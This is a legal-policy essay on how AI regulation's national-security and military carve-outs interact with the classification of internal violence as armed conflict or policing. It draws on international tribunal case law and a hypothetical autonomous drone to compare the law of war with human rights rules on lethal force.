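# AI Oversight and the Exceptions for Domestic Security and Internal Conflict

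## What carve-outs are and why classification matters

Laws on artificial intelligence usually do not cover the state's own security work. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, one of the broadest, excludes systems that serve military, defence or national security purposes, and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on war and given little attention to policing. A carve-out is a clause that removes a purpose, a user or a situation from a set of rules. International law has an older distinction with a similar effect, between armed conflict and other violence. Once violence inside a country counts as an armed conflict, the law of war governs the fighting and allows a state to kill people whom it would otherwise have to try to arrest. Classification is the legal judgement of whether a situation is an armed conflict. Carve-outs and classification largely determine which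 rules bind a government when it uses AI to watch people, pick them out or kill them, including its own citizens.

### One drone under different rules

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that an experimental AI system was steering the drone towards propane tanks at a gas station when the drone hit a wall and exploded. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The drone's small Nvidia computer is not on sale in Russia but can be found on resale markets.

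Classification is straightforward in that case because two states are at war, so the law of war covers the strike. A gas station is civilian property, and attackers may not target it unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If the station's tanks fuelled army vehicles, they may have been a lawful target, and the remaining questions are how many civilian deaths the attackers should have expected and what they did to avoid them. The lack of a human decision does not by itself make the strike unlawful, because no treaty yet bans weapons that choose their own targets.

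Suppose instead that a police force flies the same model over a city in a country at peace, looking for an armed robber hiding at a gas station. Human rights law requires the police to try to arrest him, and they may kill him only as a last resort, to protect life. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, argues in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that a machine could not meet that standard, because it could neither read a person's behaviour well enough to know whether force was necessary nor persuade him to surrender. Part of this argument is a forecast about what software will be able to read in a face or a voice, and such forecasts tend to become outdated. The duty to try other means first does not depend on the forecast. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and guards the law of war, reaches a similar view with a shorter argument.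 Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says that police use of autonomous weapons against people "would likely be incompatible" with human rights law.

A third user, an intelligence service, is a harder case. Suppose it flies the drone in the same peaceful country to follow a man its analysts suspect of planning a bombing. If the country belongs to the EU, the national security purpose can exempt the drone's software from the AI Act. But the country is still at peace, so the service remains bound by the stricter law on killing. A police force using an identical drone there would be subject to both laws.

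The law on lethal force depends on the situation, so soldiers whom a government sends to hold back a riot in peacetime work under police rules. The AI Act's exclusion depends instead on the purpose. A single flight can be exempt under one and covered by the other, so calling it a security matter settles much less than officials sometimes suggest.

### The terms

An armed conflict is violence to which the law of war applies. It may occur between states or within one. Lawyers call a conflict within a state a non-international armed conflict (NIAC). In a NIAC, a state fights an organised armed group, or such groups fight each other, and the violence exceeds a threshold for which courts have developed tests. Lawyers call riots, isolated violence and similar unrest below that threshold internal disturbances.

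The law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), permits attacks on fighters and limits harm to civilians. Human rights law governs how states treat people in both peace and war. Where both apply, lawyers commonly interpret one in light of the other. For example, human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, and in an armed conflict lawyers use IHL to help decide which killings are arbitrary. Outside armed conflict, the law-enforcement standard applies, which is the rule of last resort that bound the police in the robbery.

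*The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013), a report on a meeting of 22 experts convened by the ICRC, shows how much the rules change at the threshold of armed conflict. In combat, a soldier may kill a legitimate target without first trying to capture him, need not use a less lethal weapon even if one is available, and may accept more bystander deaths than a police officer may. Police rules also require the state to investigate, at least whenever someone alleges a violation of the right to life. The experts found it hard to decide which rules applied even in an acknowledged war, where fighters may hide among rioters and an army may be fighting and policing in the same town on the same day. Below the threshold, that difficulty disappears because combat rules do not apply to internal disturbances.

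A government can therefore gain or lose a great deal from how a situation is labelled. Over-classification, or calling policing a war, gives the state a permission to kill that it should not have. Under-classification, or calling a war policing, can look humane because the stricter policing rules still formally apply, but it also lets a government deny that it owes anyone the protections of the law of war.

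An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. On 4 September 2026, its 128 member states agreed on the basic elements of a definition, according to the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, includes systems whose target parameters are set by a human. The chair explained at the September session that if personnel pick out one particular enemy formation, they have chosen the target themselves. If they name a class of targets and the machine decides which members to hit, the weapon is autonomous.

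According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair also recorded that the definition rests on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to define it by purpose or primary function. A drone that meets the definition when an army uses it therefore has the same capability when a police force uses it. The treaty's rules might still not apply to police use, because the 2025 draft included a phrase, still in dispute, that tied the definition to the scope of the CCW, which is armed conflict.

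An AI decision-support system is software that ranks, flags or recommends people or places for action by a human. It might sort phone records and put a name at the top of a list. Because a person decides whether to strike, arrest or watch, the software falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, however little that person adds to its recommendation. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI warns that people can rely too heavily on the output of such systems, and that the systems can be unreliable.

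An oversight regime is any set of binding rules, reviews or reporting duties that limits how people build or use AI. Examples include the AI Act and the legal review that many armies must carry out before they field a new weapon. A company's voluntary principles do not count. Some carve-outs from such regimes are self-judging exceptions, which apply whenever the state relying on them says they do.

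### Why states want carve-outs

One of the two general reasons governments give for carve-outs is operational, and combines secrecy with speed. If a state must disclose how its targeting software works or which data trained it, its adversaries learn this too. The CCW's 2025 draft makes even the exchange of experience about weapons reviews voluntary and subject to "national security considerations". Turkey went further in September 2026 and put on record that nothing in the group's final report should oblige it to share source code or training data. Speed matters most in defence against missiles. Systems such as the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome have had some autonomy for years, and requiring a person to deliberate over each interception would defeat their purpose.

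The other reason is that each state has sovereignty over its internal order, so outsiders should not supervise how it keeps the peace on its territory. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and *Recital 24* of the AI Act, available from Mishcon de Reya, relies on that. *Recital 24* also states that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military and defence uses. For national security, it cites the operational needs of the work and national rules.

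These reasons have some force, but each justifies a narrower exemption than the carve-outs that rely on it. Secrecy can justify withholding information from the public, but it is a poor reason to prevent review by a judge or inspector with clearance. The need for speed can justify exempting a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but it is a weak reason to exempt software that ranks suspects over several weeks. Sovereignty is a reason for states to write their own rules, but it does not ensure that they have written any. The argument from international law fits the army at war much better than the intelligence service at peace, because outside armed conflict the law of war does not apply and only human rights law and the state's own statutes remain.

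A more practical defence of the exemption, which governments seldom put so bluntly, is that there may be no regime without it. The CCW works by consensus. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty at the review conference in November 2026, and the states settled for two more years of drafting, with the legal status of the text to be decided afterwards. Anyone who wants such states inside a treaty has to consider what they would accept.

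### The worry, in three claims

Critics think that the exemptions fall where people most need the rules. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, contend that European governments' biometric surveillance and algorithmic risk scoring remain largely unregulated where national security is the purpose. An article that the digital rights network EDRi published, EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025), names mass surveillance of protests and discriminatory migration practices among the likely results. Both arguments start from what the law leaves out, and an omission in a statute is evidence that a use could escape. It takes other evidence to show that the use exists, or that it is worse than what goes on under the rules. The worry really contains three claims, and someone could accept one and reject the next:

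- A gap exists. Because of a carve-out or a classification, some uses of AI against people fall under no binding oversight regime, or under a clearly weaker one.
- The least-overseen uses gather in that gap.
- The gap weakens the rules outside it.

The main objection to the claim that a gap exists is that a system excluded from one law can still be covered by others. Human rights law continues to apply, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that other applicable laws may limit the exception's effect, as may the difficulty of telling national security from public security. But although the intelligence service in the example cannot lawfully kill its suspect, there may still be nobody whose job is to test the software that picked him out or look at its error rate. Statutes, treaties or court decisions that impose comparable duties to test, record and review would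 refute the claim. Those duties vary between states even in war. Turkey, which has not joined the 1977 protocol that contains the duty to review new weapons, told the September session that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

Evidence on whether the worst-supervised uses of AI gather in exempt settings is hard to get, because the secrecy that exempts a system also hides it. The public learns about these deployments through leaks, lawsuits and wreckage, which give a skewed sample. The evidence is also confounded, because armies use weapons and armed AI will therefore turn up in war whether or not a carve-out exists. For example, the AI Act would not have bound Russia in the case of the Zaporizhzhia drone, even without the Act's military exclusion. To support the claim, the records need to show lightly supervised systems in exempt settings where comparable systems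 in covered settings face real checks, and preferably some sign that officials chose the exempt label for that reason.

The argument that the gap weakens the rules around it is about AI systems and programmes moving between exempt and regulated uses. A police force might borrow an army's system, or a ministry might relabel a policing programme as national security. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, sees the problem in the move from military to civilian use. The ICRC similarly warns that autonomous weapons that states build for use against people may spread beyond armed conflict. The Centre for Future Generations argues in *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) that the AI Act's exclusion already looks "less like a carve-out and more like a blind spot", partly because EU members are deploying American national security tools.

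Influence can also run the other way, from civil regulation to defence. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025), written for the defence community, also treats the boundaries of carve-outs as porous, but it warns that civil regulation will have unintended consequences for defence. If it is right, good practices could spread into exempt uses as well as bad practices out of them, and the direction of influence has to be shown case by case.

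An oversight regime survives its carve-out if it keeps binding the uses it was written for. By this modest standard, the AI Act can survive even if armies ignore it, provided that a police force buying face-recognition software still has to comply when the vendor first sold the product to an army or when the interior minister starts to describe the programme as counter-terrorism. The regime fails if the police can leave it at will. A regime that meets this standard can still be badly inadequate, because its rules don't make people any safer from the exempt uses.

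## How violence inside a state is classified as armed conflict or policing

The law of war applies to violence inside a country only when the facts meet a test, so a government cannot leave the rules on policing just by announcing that it is at war. The 1949 Geneva Conventions, the core treaties of the law of war, share one article on internal conflicts, known as Common Article 3. It sets minimum rules for an "armed conflict not of an international character" but does not define one. The delegates discussed a list of criteria and left it out. Radin and Coats explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict* (2016) that many states welcomed the vagueness because they did not want to seem to give rebels legitimacy or let outsiders into their internal affairs. The vagueness also suited people who wanted the article to protect as many victims as possible.

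### The Tadić test

Courts now use a definition of armed conflict set in 1995 by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the UN court that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb defendant, had challenged the court's power to try him. In paragraph 70 of their decision, the appeals judges held that an armed conflict exists whenever states use armed force against each other. Inside a state, they required "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organised armed groups", or between such groups.

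The trial judges in the same case turned this into two criteria that must both be met, the intensity of the violence and the organisation of the parties. These criteria separate armed conflict from banditry, short-lived insurrections and isolated acts of terrorism. States wrote a similar formula into the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), and military manuals and UN inquiries rely on it.

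The ICTY has mostly taken "protracted" to refer more to the intensity of violence than to its duration. In Haradinaj, a case about Kosovo in 1998, the judges concluded that earlier courts had used the word this way. Paragraph 49 of that judgment lists signs of intensity, none of them essential, including the number of civilians who flee, the weapons used, the destruction and casualties, the number of troops deployed and any involvement of the UN Security Council. The ICTY's 2008 judgment in Boškoski, a case about Macedonia, adds signs from other cases, such as fighting that spreads over territory and time, sieges, front lines, closed roads and ceasefires. It also treats the way a state's police and army use force as evidence of whether there is an armed conflict.

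Judges can identify the day on which violence inside a state became an armed conflict. According to the American Society of International Law, the Haradinaj judges found that the violence in Kosovo became intense enough on 22 April 1998, based on frequent shelling, daily clashes, civilians fleeing and an unprecedented deployment of the Yugoslav army. The date mattered because two counts of the indictment concerned events four days earlier, on 18 April.

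For organisation, paragraphs 199 to 203 of Boškoski sort the signs into five groups:

- A command structure, such as a headquarters that appoints commanders, authorises operations, issues internal regulations and has a spokesperson.
- The ability to carry out organised operations, with a common strategy, control of territory, or units that coordinate with each other.
- Logistics, meaning recruitment, training, communications equipment and a supply of weapons and uniforms.
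- Enough discipline to apply the basic rules of Common Article 3.
- The ability to speak with one voice, for example in negotiating a ceasefire.

An armed group can meet the organization criterion without resembling an army, as long as its leaders have enough control over the members for the group to be able to apply the basic rules of the law of war. A Belgian military court found that the armed groups in Somalia in 1993 did not meet even this standard, because they were anarchic and had no responsible command. A group that often breaks the law of war can still meet the criterion, since some terrorist attacks require a lot of planning and a chain of command.

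These lists name the factors a judge should consider but don't set a threshold for meeting them. Gaggioli and Kilibarda, in *Counterterrorism and the risk of over-classification of situations of violence*, criticise the tribunal for comparing one Balkan war with another without explaining why a given factor mattered. They point out that the judges accepted the Kosovo Liberation Army as organised despite finding that it had no disciplinary rules or mechanisms. They propose replacing the list with two requirements. A group must be able to keep up a continuum of attacks, and it must have some means of holding its members to account. This is a better test than counting indicators because the requirements follow from two reasons for having the law of war, which are that there is a sustained fight to regulate and that both sides could obey the rules.

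### The higher threshold of Additional Protocol II

Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty with more detailed rules for internal conflicts, has a stricter test. The conflict must involve the state's own armed forces, so fighting between two rebel groups does not qualify. The rebels must be under responsible command, and they must control enough territory to carry out sustained and concerted military operations and to apply the Protocol's rules. The Protocol's first article excludes internal disturbances. Russia's Constitutional Court held in 1995 that the Protocol applied to the war in Chechnya, where the separatists had tanks, rocket installations and combat planes.

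Many states with internal conflicts have never joined Additional Protocol II. Radin and Coats (2016) list India, Pakistan, Syria, Israel and the United States, among others. The Protocol's threshold therefore matters less for the use of force than its place in the treaties suggests. The rules that let soldiers attack fighters without first trying to arrest them already apply, mostly as customary law, once violence crosses the lower threshold of Common Article 3. A government can rely on those rules without showing that its opponents hold any territory.

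### La Tablada, 1989

On 23 January 1989, 42 armed members of a movement known as the MTP attacked an infantry barracks at La Tablada, in Buenos Aires province. They said they were trying to stop a rumoured military coup against Argentina's elected president, Raúl Alfonsín. The army retook the base after about 30 hours. The fighting killed 29 of the attackers and several state agents, according to *The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights and international humanitarian law* (2010).

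Survivors filed a complaint, Abella v. Argentina, with the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (1997), the human rights body of the Organization of American States. They argued that the army had violated the law of war by using excessive force and illegal means. Argentina replied that the law of war did not apply, though it had described the recapture as a military operation and prosecuted the attackers for rebellion.

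Most of the indicators of intensity were missing. The fighting took place at one site and lasted less than two days, with no front line and no siege of a town. There was also little evidence of organisation beyond the careful planning and coordination of the assault. The Commission nonetheless found that an armed conflict had taken place, giving weight to the concerted nature of the attack, the direct involvement of the armed forces, and the nature and level of the violence. It distinguished the event from a violent demonstration, a hostage-taking by bandits or a political assassination because the attackers had carried out a military operation against a military base.

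The decision is usually cited for the view that a very short fight can be an armed conflict, but it is a generous reading of the test. A group whose members are killed or imprisoned after one battle has not shown that it can keep up a continuum of attacks, so La Tablada would probably fail the requirements of Gaggioli and Kilibarda. The complainants' success on this point meant that the law of war protected attackers who had surrendered, but also that the army could shoot at the others without first trying to arrest them.

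### Macedonia, 2001

The violence in Macedonia lasted months and involved a larger force. In January 2001 armed Albanians attacked police stations. By March the fighting had spread to the Tetovo and Kumanovo regions, the president had mobilised army units, and the army was reportedly using tanks, 120-millimetre mortars and helicopter gunships. The Security Council condemned the violence and called on all parties to respect the law of war. In June about 250 members of the National Liberation Army (NLA), an ethnic Albanian armed group, moved into the village of Aračinovo, within mortar range of the capital, Skopje. On 8 August an NLA ambush killed ten soldiers.

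Some of the evidence supported the opposite conclusion. The judges complained that much of the evidence came from media reports and that it was often unclear who had done the shooting. Casualties could be low for weeks at a time. The government's crisis centre counted 93 NLA attacks on the security forces between 5 and 24 July, which killed one person and injured 16.

The evidence of organisation was stronger. The NLA had numbered brigades under named commanders, took part in ceasefires that NATO brokered, and had a political representative, Ali Ahmeti, who signed an agreement with the country's two main Albanian parties. A case brief by the legal publisher Quimbee gives its strength as 2,500 fighters in four brigades. After the July ceasefire, the crisis centre estimated that the NLA controlled 39 villages. The 250 fighters who agreed to leave Aračinovo under escort did so, which suggests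 that their leaders could make them keep an agreement.

The dispute reached the ICTY because prosecutors charged Ljube Boškoski, who had been interior minister, and Johan Tarčulovski over a police operation in the village of Ljuboten on 12 August 2001. The court could try the two men only if an armed conflict existed at the time, and Boškoski's lawyers denied that one did. "It was a series of violent incidents," one of them told the court, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR). They compared Macedonia with Northern Ireland, which they said no state had recognised as an armed conflict, and argued that terrorist acts should not count towards intensity. The judges answered that an isolated terrorist act does not amount to an armed conflict, but that such acts do count towards intensity when they form part of a protracted campaign. Boškoski's own conduct in office did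 not help this defence, because in May 2001 he had set up a working group to gather evidence of war crimes in Macedonia, and war crimes can occur only in connection with an armed conflict.

The ICTY judges found that an internal armed conflict existed by August 2001, but they saw little sign of a battle in Ljuboten itself. They accepted that shots might have come from around one family's houses, but found no evidence of other resistance to the police. A police raid on a village can thus fall within an armed conflict because of fighting elsewhere in the country, provided that the raid is closely related to that fighting. The classification helped the prosecution of state agents in this case, but a government criticized for killing suspects may hope that the same classification will excuse it.

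### Adding up the violence of several groups

The Tadić test works best when there are two sides, but the conflict in northern Mali in 2012 had at least five. Ansar Dine, a local Islamist militia, and Al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb (AQIM) jointly held the city of Timbuktu. A third jihadist group split from AQIM and later rejoined the alliance. The MNLA, a mostly secular separatist movement, coordinated attacks with the jihadists and then broke with them. All of these groups fought the Malian army. On 26 June 2024 the ICC convicted Al Hassan, who had led the Islamic police in Timbuktu, of war crimes and crimes against humanity (ICC, *Questions and answers*, 2024).

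His lawyers argued that the judges had to assess the violence between each group and the army separately, a traditional method known as the bilateral approach. Suppose four groups are fighting the same army in one province and each makes a few dozen attacks a year. Under the bilateral approach, none may reach the required intensity, even if the province as a whole looks like a war zone. The ICC judges rejected the argument in a footnote. They added up the violence, noting that the groups had coordinated their military actions.

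Pavle Kilibarda, a legal scholar at the University of Geneva, agrees that there was an armed conflict in Mali but objects to this method in *The ICC's Al Hassan Case* (Articles of War, 2024). He argues that the judges discarded settled law without saying how closely groups must work together before their violence can be added up. They counted the MNLA's brief, opportunistic cooperation as well as the close alliance between Ansar Dine and AQIM. He thinks they could have avoided the problem by treating Ansar Dine and AQIM as a single group, since the two seem to have had one chain of command. He worries more that other courts and governments will use the looser method to classify policing situations as armed conflicts.

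Chiara Redaelli, a legal adviser who defends adding up, replies in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium* (2025) that the bilateral approach leads to under-classification. Myanmar, for example, has so many groups, and their coalitions change so often, that the approach could lead lawyers to find no conflict in places that plainly have one. Supporters of adding up disagree about when to do it. The ICRC requires coordination between the groups, while Jann Kleffner would count all the fighting in the same area and period. Redaelli accepts Kleffner's condition but also requires the groups to have a common enemy.

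Her extra condition does little where the enemy is the government, because every group that fights the government meets it. If two gangs and a separatist cell in one city were each organised enough, their combined violence could count as a war even if they had never spoken to each other. The ICRC's requirement is harder to prove in a place like Myanmar, but it makes a group's classification depend on its own choice to join a common fight. That matters because adding the groups' violence together changes the legal position of every member of every group. A man whose group has carried out three attacks can become a lawful target because of three hundred attacks by its allies.

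### Why states deny conflicts and why they assert them

In the past, states routinely denied that they were fighting internal wars. The American jurist Richard Baxter remarked that their first line of defence against the law of war was to deny that it applied. Admitting a conflict meant admitting that the government had lost control of part of the country, and it seemed to raise rebels from criminals to a party with standing. It also brought duties of humane treatment, and in 1949 it offered states little in return. Such denial can do harm when the violence is too severe for police methods, because soldiers then fight a war under policing rules that nobody expects them to follow.

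Two legal changes have given governments more reason to classify internal violence as armed conflict. Human rights law became stricter about killing and detention in peacetime, and lawyers came to accept that many of the combat rules for wars between states also apply in internal conflicts. Radin and Coats observe that the law of internal conflict can now give a government more freedom than it takes away. It gives the state wider permission to kill and lets it detain people for security reasons without the full court review that human rights law requires. Gaggioli and Kilibarda see over-classification as armed conflict in the American drone strike that killed the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011, and in Egypt's combat-style response to attacks with no apparent link to the insurgency in Sinai. The recent American claim to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels may be another example.

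Opportunism is only part of the explanation. Terrorist networks split, merge and rename themselves, and sometimes even their leaders do not know who belongs to them. Because the criteria are vague, an official who cannot tell whether two cells take orders from the same person may easily assume in good faith that a conflict exists and covers both.

Some scholars defend a wider use of the war label. Peter Margulies argues that terrorists have more opportunity to act with impunity under human rights law, and Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane think that the scale of major attacks fits war better than policing. These are reasons for a state to want combat rules, but they do not show that a particular group is organised or that the fighting is intense. Human rights law already lets police kill when nothing less will stop an imminent threat to life. Gaggioli and Kilibarda add that treating policing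 as war may fuel the violence it is meant to end. Wrongly applying combat rules is also harder to correct than wrongly denying a conflict, because a government can later admit that a conflict exists but cannot undo killings.

### Small groups with autonomous weapons

The organisation criterion partly reflects the fact that violence on the scale of a war used to require many people acting in coordination. Radin and Coats ask what happens when autonomous weapons do much of the fighting. When they wrote, armed groups' use of such weapons was still hypothetical, though they foresaw that groups would build them from cheap commercial parts. Cheap drones are now widespread, and even the type of computer used in the Zaporizhzhia drone is available second-hand.

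Radin and Coats's mildest point has held up best. Machines need no food, barracks or pay, and a few of them can replace the team at a roadblock. A group that uses them may therefore have a shorter chain of command, fewer recruits and simpler supply lines, and so show fewer of the signs of organisation on the Boškoski list. Radin and Coats argue that this should not change the classification, because a small, simple group may find it easier to obey the law of war than a large, complex one. But judges who look for headquarters and uniforms could miss a real armed group. Software can also cause the opposite mistake. A program that maps who phones whom will produce what looks like a network whether or not anyone in it gives orders, and an official could mistake the diagram for proof of organisation.

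Radin and Coats imagine a group of five people whose weapons cause violence on the scale of a war. They doubt that five people could be a "party" to a conflict under Common Article 3, because the word implies a collective with some structure. If five were enough, the organisation criterion would mean almost nothing. If they are not, the state must respond to war-like violence under police rules. This dilemma is still open in principle, and La Tablada makes it harder to resolve, since 42 people were enough there. It is less urgent than it looks when the weapons are cheap drones. A long campaign still needs people to buy, arm, repair and launch them, so the five will usually have helpers. The police also need no combat rules to shoot down a drone, because human rights law protects people, not machines, though they must take care that the wreckage does not hurt anyone. The state needs the law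 of war only for permission to kill the five people without trying to arrest them, and police forces are used to dealing with groups of that size.

The argument about control is the weakest of the three. Radin and Coats suggest that a group may fail the test if its loss of control over weapons after launch is widespread, because it could then no longer ensure that its attacks respect the law. But the minimum in Boškoski is control over the group's members. Armed groups have long used weapons that they cannot steer after release. The NLA laid landmines, and the judges mentioned them among the signs of growing violence. A commander who can order his fighters not to launch a drone over a market can still comply with the law. The argument would also let a group escape its duties under the law of war by choosing weapons that it cannot control, which would be a strange result.

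### Attacks that kill few people

Radin and Coats think that autonomous weapons are less likely to upset the intensity criterion. They describe a conflict in which machines mostly destroy other machines. If judges gave wrecked drones the same weight as dead people, a battle between cheap devices could start an armed conflict and so allow the sides to kill each other's members. If judges gave them less weight, heavy fighting might never count as an armed conflict. Radin and Coats admit that this problem would arise only in narrow circumstances, where machines replace human casualties without causing new ones among civilians. Those circumstances don't include the use of drones to hunt people. In the Macedonia case, the judges also gave weight to troop movements, ceasefires and fleeing civilians, so the casualty count need not decide whether the intensity criterion is met.

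In *Non-International Armed Conflicts And New Technologies*, the international lawyer Giulia Baj worries that violence may never reach the threshold of armed conflict when a state's weapons are precise enough to kill one man and nobody else, or when an armed group's hobby drones and cyber-attacks do limited damage. Her example of precision is the 2022 American strike on the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri, which according to American intelligence left everyone else in the building unhurt. For an attack without direct casualties, she cites the 2007 cyber-attacks on Estonia, which lasted for weeks and hit the websites of banks, ministries and parliament.

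She proposes that judges decide whether violence is intense enough by asking whether attacks threaten basic human rights in a way that peacetime law cannot deal with. If a drone or a cyber-attack disabled a dam and the flood killed several people and destroyed their houses, she would be ready to call the violence intense enough. She rejects a fixed number of battle deaths, such as the thresholds of 25 and 1,000 that researchers have used, because deaths are hard to count during the fighting and a law that required a thousand of them would apply too late.

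The proposal has two weaknesses. The dam attack could be a single event, and under the Tadić test single events are a police matter, however terrible they are. More seriously, Baj wants a flexible threshold to protect human rights through the guarantees of the law of war, but lowering the threshold also makes it lawful to kill people whom the police would have had to arrest. It may therefore leave people's lives less protected.

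Her factual premise is also becoming outdated for drones. She wrote that the drones of armed groups might not reach the required intensity "at least for the time being". One small drone does little damage, but the test applies to the whole campaign, and hundreds of strikes that kill soldiers and empty villages can meet it. Judges may also overrate the violence if they simply count attacks, because one person can launch fifty cheap drones in an afternoon. For cyber-attacks, Baj's question still has no good answer. The Tallinn Manual, an expert manual on cyber warfare, accepts that cyber operations alone could start an internal armed conflict, but only in rare cases.

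Baj also considers Arne Willy Dahl and Magnus Sandbu's theory, which is based on the state's behaviour. On their view, an armed conflict begins when the authorities have to use military methods that the peacetime right to life would forbid. She likes that a government could no longer fight a war while denying it, but rejects the theory mainly because some conflicts involve only armed groups. The theory would also let a government create the evidence for its own permission to use combat methods simply by using them. The criteria that the delegates discussed in 1949 guarded against this, because one test was whether the government was *obliged* to use its regular military forces. When a government deployed tanks and thousands of reservists, as in Macedonia, its decision was fair evidence that the police could not cope. An armed drone over a neighbourhood costs little and puts no officer at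 risk, so a government may send one when the police could have managed. Judges should therefore give its use little weight as evidence.

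## How the classification changes the lawful use of AI-enabled force

In an armed conflict, whether a state may kill someone depends mainly on who that person is, while outside one it depends on what the person is doing at that moment. This matters for AI because software can quickly check a face or a phone number against a list but has more trouble judging whether someone is about to kill. In *Defending the Boundary*, a legal study for the Geneva Academy, Brehm (2017) writes that the law of war permits force against whole categories of people, while human rights law makes the state justify force against each person individually. She therefore finds some room for autonomous weapons in war, but calls their lawful scope under human rights law "extremely limited".

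### The two sets of rules

The two bodies of law differ at every stage of a killing, from the choice of target to the inquiry afterwards.

| | Law of war, in combat | Law-enforcement standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be a target | Fighters at any time, unless they have surrendered or are wounded, sick or captured; civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting | Only someone who poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury |
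| Warning and capture | Attackers warn civilians where circumstances permit, but need not warn a fighter | Officers warn, try to arrest and use less harmful means first, unless this is impossible |
| Harm to weigh | Expected harm to civilians against the military advantage; harm to the fighter does not count | Harm to the target and to bystanders against the threat that the target poses |
| Afterwards | The state investigates suspected war crimes | The state investigates at least whenever someone alleges an unlawful killing |

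According to the ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts in 2015* (2015), members of an armed group count as fighters, and so as lawful targets, only if they have a continuous combat function. On that view, a man who only keeps the group's accounts is a civilian, and soldiers may attack him only while he takes part in the fighting.

Police rules can forbid a shooting even when nothing else would stop the suspect. An officer must let a fleeing thief escape, for example, if the thief threatens nobody's life. Gaggioli explains that planning duties also differ, because soldiers must take constant care to spare civilians, whereas police must plan to avoid using force at all, including against the suspect.

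### A 90 per cent match

Suppose a government drone circles over a town. It carries a camera, face-matching software and a small explosive charge, and it can fire without further approval. The software compares passers-by with a list of members of an armed group. It flags a man who has just left a bakery, with a match of 90 per cent. He is carrying a bag, and two other customers are a few metres behind him.

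The match score may mean only that two faces look very similar on the software's own scale. Suppose the drone scans 10,000 people, ten of whom are on the list. It finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one per cent of everyone else, or about 100 people, so only nine of its 109 flags are correct, about 8 per cent. The engineers may have adjusted the scale so that nine in ten flags at this level are correct, but a correct flag shows only that the man is on the list. If one in five names on the list belongs to someone who is not a fighter, the chance that a man flagged at this level is a fighter is roughly 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent.

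No fixed confidence percentage makes an attack lawful in war. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and the ICRC thinks they must presume a person is protected if they are in doubt. If a drone can circle for another twenty minutes, its users have little excuse for haste. They could compare a second image, check the location of the person's phone or ask an analyst to look. Software could do the first two itself. If such a check was available and nobody made it, a strike at 90 per cent confidence would probably be unlawful even under the more permissive rules of war.

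If the man is a fighter, soldiers need not warn him. The ICRC holds that they should not kill a fighter whom they could clearly capture without extra risk to themselves, although this limit is controversial. Drones weaken the limit because sending an arrest team is nearly always riskier for soldiers than firing from the air. A state that owns the drone can therefore almost always say that capture would have been more dangerous.

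The attacker must then weigh the expected deaths of the two customers against the military advantage of killing the man. Software can find the customers on the camera image and estimate how far the blast will reach, probably better than a tired operator can. But the military advantage depends on what the man does for his group and how the war is going. His death may matter much less if a ceasefire is due the next day. If the machine fires without human approval, a commander has to decide in advance how many bystander deaths to accept for each man on the list, on every street the drone may pass.

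That problem is central to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The user of such a weapon does not know who will trigger a strike, or where or when, and must therefore judge when activating it whether every possible strike would be lawful. The ICRC's legal staff think this is manageable for a tank or a warship, which remains a military object from hour to hour, but a person's status can change in seconds. In the ICRC's example, a soldier laying down his weapon to surrender may look the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder his weapon and shoot. Better software may learn to tell them apart, but it would still be applying a judgement its user made before seeing either man.

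Under police rules, even a 100 per cent match would only give officers a reason to find the man and perhaps to arrest him. To justify killing him, the state would need evidence that he was about to kill or seriously injure someone, and standing outside a bakery with a bag is not evidence of that. Even a pistol in the bag would not be enough unless he threatened someone with it. If he did, the drone should still warn him by loudspeaker if there is time, and the state must use something less harmful if that would work. The explosive charge has only one setting, and it would probably hit the customers as well. A machine could lawfully find the man, follow him, alert officers and record what happens, but its power to fire on the basis of a match would have to be removed.

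The drone's log might make a later investigation easier in one respect, because it would hold the video, the time and the score, which are better evidence than an officer's memory. But the only reason it would record for killing the man is that his score passed a limit. If no person considered whether to kill him, investigators would have to turn to the people who set the limit, compiled the list and launched the drone.

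### Both bodies of law in one town

All this assumes that someone knows which rules apply. The experts at the meeting that Gaggioli reported found this hard to determine even in an acknowledged war. They considered a fighter asleep at home with his family, in an area that the government controls. A narrow majority thought that soldiers could attack him under the law of war, arguing that his status was decisive and that sparing fighters who pose no immediate threat would erase the difference between fighters and civilians. The minority wanted to apply the body of law that best fitted all the facts: he is a fighter, but he is asleep and away from other fighters, and soldiers could arrest him.

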